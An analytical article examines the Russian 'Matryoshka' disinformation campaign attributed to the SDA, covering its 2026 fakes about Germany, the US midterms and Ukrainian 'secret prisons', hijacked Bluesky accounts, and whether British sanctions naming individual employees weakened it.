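In September, the operators were targeting several countries at once. Lautman describes fakes about Sweden's election and about Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister. On 3 September, Germany and Ukraine announced a joint programme to build 5,000 long-range drones. Within about a week, Matryoshka was accusing Chancellor Friedrich Merz of stealing €700 million meant for Ukraine. Another fake claimed that Germany would keep the drones because Ukraine would no longer exist by the end of 2027.

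The same month, Lautman reported on doctored videos about the US midterms in which actors such as Sarah Jessica Parker seemed to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles. Some of the posts carried the hashtag #midterms2026. Lautman credits unnamed researchers with finding the videos and gives no viewing figures.

The "secret prisons" campaign in November also followed the news quickly. On 2 November, residents of a village outside Kyiv said that dozens of military personnel had been discovered in the basement of a private house. Two days later, The Insider reported on fakes that presented the incident as evidence of a network of torture sites. One, falsely attributed to Human Rights Watch, claimed that Ukraine had hundreds of these sites. Another, with the logo of the Polish broadcaster TVP World, claimed that kidnappers had taken a €30,000 ransom for two Polish hostages and then broken off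 contact.

This record shows that the operation survived, but not whether it kept up its earlier pace. Researchers have counted different things on different platforms, from single posts to whole stories, and nobody appears to have published a count that uses the same method before and after May 2026. A 20% drop in output, for example, could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Did the operators hijack Bluesky accounts again?

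Matryoshka kept posting on Bluesky after May 2026, but there is no public evidence that it used hijacked accounts there again. Weber lists Bluesky among the platforms that carried the German fakes and notes that it often removed them fairly quickly, but his article does not mention stolen accounts. Neither do Lautman's and The Insider's reports on the later campaigns.

In the second half of the year, Zoé D. and IFTAS documented other pro-Russian accounts, which the operators had opened themselves rather than stolen.

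The lack of new reports is only moderately good evidence that the hijackings stopped. Researchers who study an election usually search for particular claims and logos, so they might record a fake on a real person's page without checking whether the owner had posted it. Bluesky could also have dealt with a few more cases privately, as it seems to have done in the first weeks of the original campaign. But a second wave of several hundred hijacked accounts would probably have become public, since journalists and researchers now knew what to look for and victims such as Alex Ward had complained in public.

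If the operators did give up the method, sanctions are an unlikely reason, because they don't stop anyone from trying a leaked password. The operators may have run out of working accounts. Bluesky made owners reset some of them, and the news coverage may have prompted other people to change reused passwords. The posts averaged only about 50 views, which would also have given the operators little reason to look for more accounts.

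Exposure may therefore have worked better against the method than against the organisation. Bluesky and its users can protect accounts once they know that intruders are getting in with old passwords, but knowing that the intruders may work for the SDA does not help them do so.

### Does naming individuals make a difference?

The best argument for naming junior staff is that they have more choice than their bosses. Gambashidze has built his career on work for the Russian state, and sanctions are unlikely to make him leave it, especially as he may have no bank account they could freeze. A 25-year-old translator could take another job. Anyone considering a job at the SDA now also has to consider that their name could leak and a foreign government could publish it. If enough applicants are put off, the company will have to pay more or hire less qualified staff, such as translators with weaker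 French.

The Treasury says its sanctions are meant to change behaviour, not to punish, and that people can apply to come off the list. In principle, this gives an employee a reason to resign. No SDA employee is publicly known to have resigned for that reason, but anyone who did would have little reason to announce it.

Naming people also gives banks and technology companies a clear legal basis for refusing them. A payment firm may hesitate to close an account on a researcher's suspicion that its owner spreads propaganda, but not if the owner is on an official list. The same applies to companies that sell hosting, advertising or voice-cloning software. Bluesky benefits less because it can remove a fake account without knowing who runs it. The benefit also depends on customers using their real names, which propagandists have obvious reasons to avoid.

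Sanctions can disrupt a pro-Kremlin news website, but the people behind it can recover quickly. Britain sanctioned two such sites, Euromore and Golos, in December 2025, and the UK government says they then ceased regular operations. By May it was sanctioning two more, Euroview and Govorit, as their replacements. The people behind them had started again within five months, though under new names and presumably without most of their old readers.

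The SDA seems able to adapt in the same way. Britain says the company uses a new organisation, Caspian 2030, to interfere in former Soviet countries. Setting up another organisation takes some paperwork, but a government has to discover it, connect it to the SDA and prepare a legal case before sanctioning it.

Timofey Vasiliev's career is another reason for doubt. The EU sanctioned him in July 2023, when he was a department head at ANO Dialog, another of the Kremlin's contractors. When Britain sanctioned him in May 2026, it still described him as a senior employee there. Nearly three years under EU sanctions had not made him quit or his employer dismiss him. But he is only one person, and a manager with Kremlin connections had less to gain by leaving than a junior translator would.

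The effect is also limited because Britain has named only 66 people from the SDA, while Lyndell describes a team of hundreds, some of them from outside the company. The SDA also files press coverage as proof of its work, and it may use a foreign government's announcement about its importance in the same way.

The sanctions may have weakened Matryoshka even though it survived. Nobody knows how many videos it would have made without them, or how good they would have been. The SDA may have lost skilled employees and replaced part of their work with AI translation and cloned voices, in which case its output could have grown even as the sanctions hurt it. It is also possible that the sanctions changed nothing. Mistakes in the videos don't show which is true, because the operators were reusing old videos and adapting their material badly well before Britain began naming junior staff.

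The company's own records would be better evidence than its posts. Leaked files have already shown its job titles, quotas and staff lists. Files from before and after May 2026 could show whether named employees left, whether translators' pay rose faster than other salaries, and how long vacancies stayed open. A rise in resignations among the 49 whom Britain named, but not among their colleagues in similar jobs, would be the clearest sign that the package had worked.
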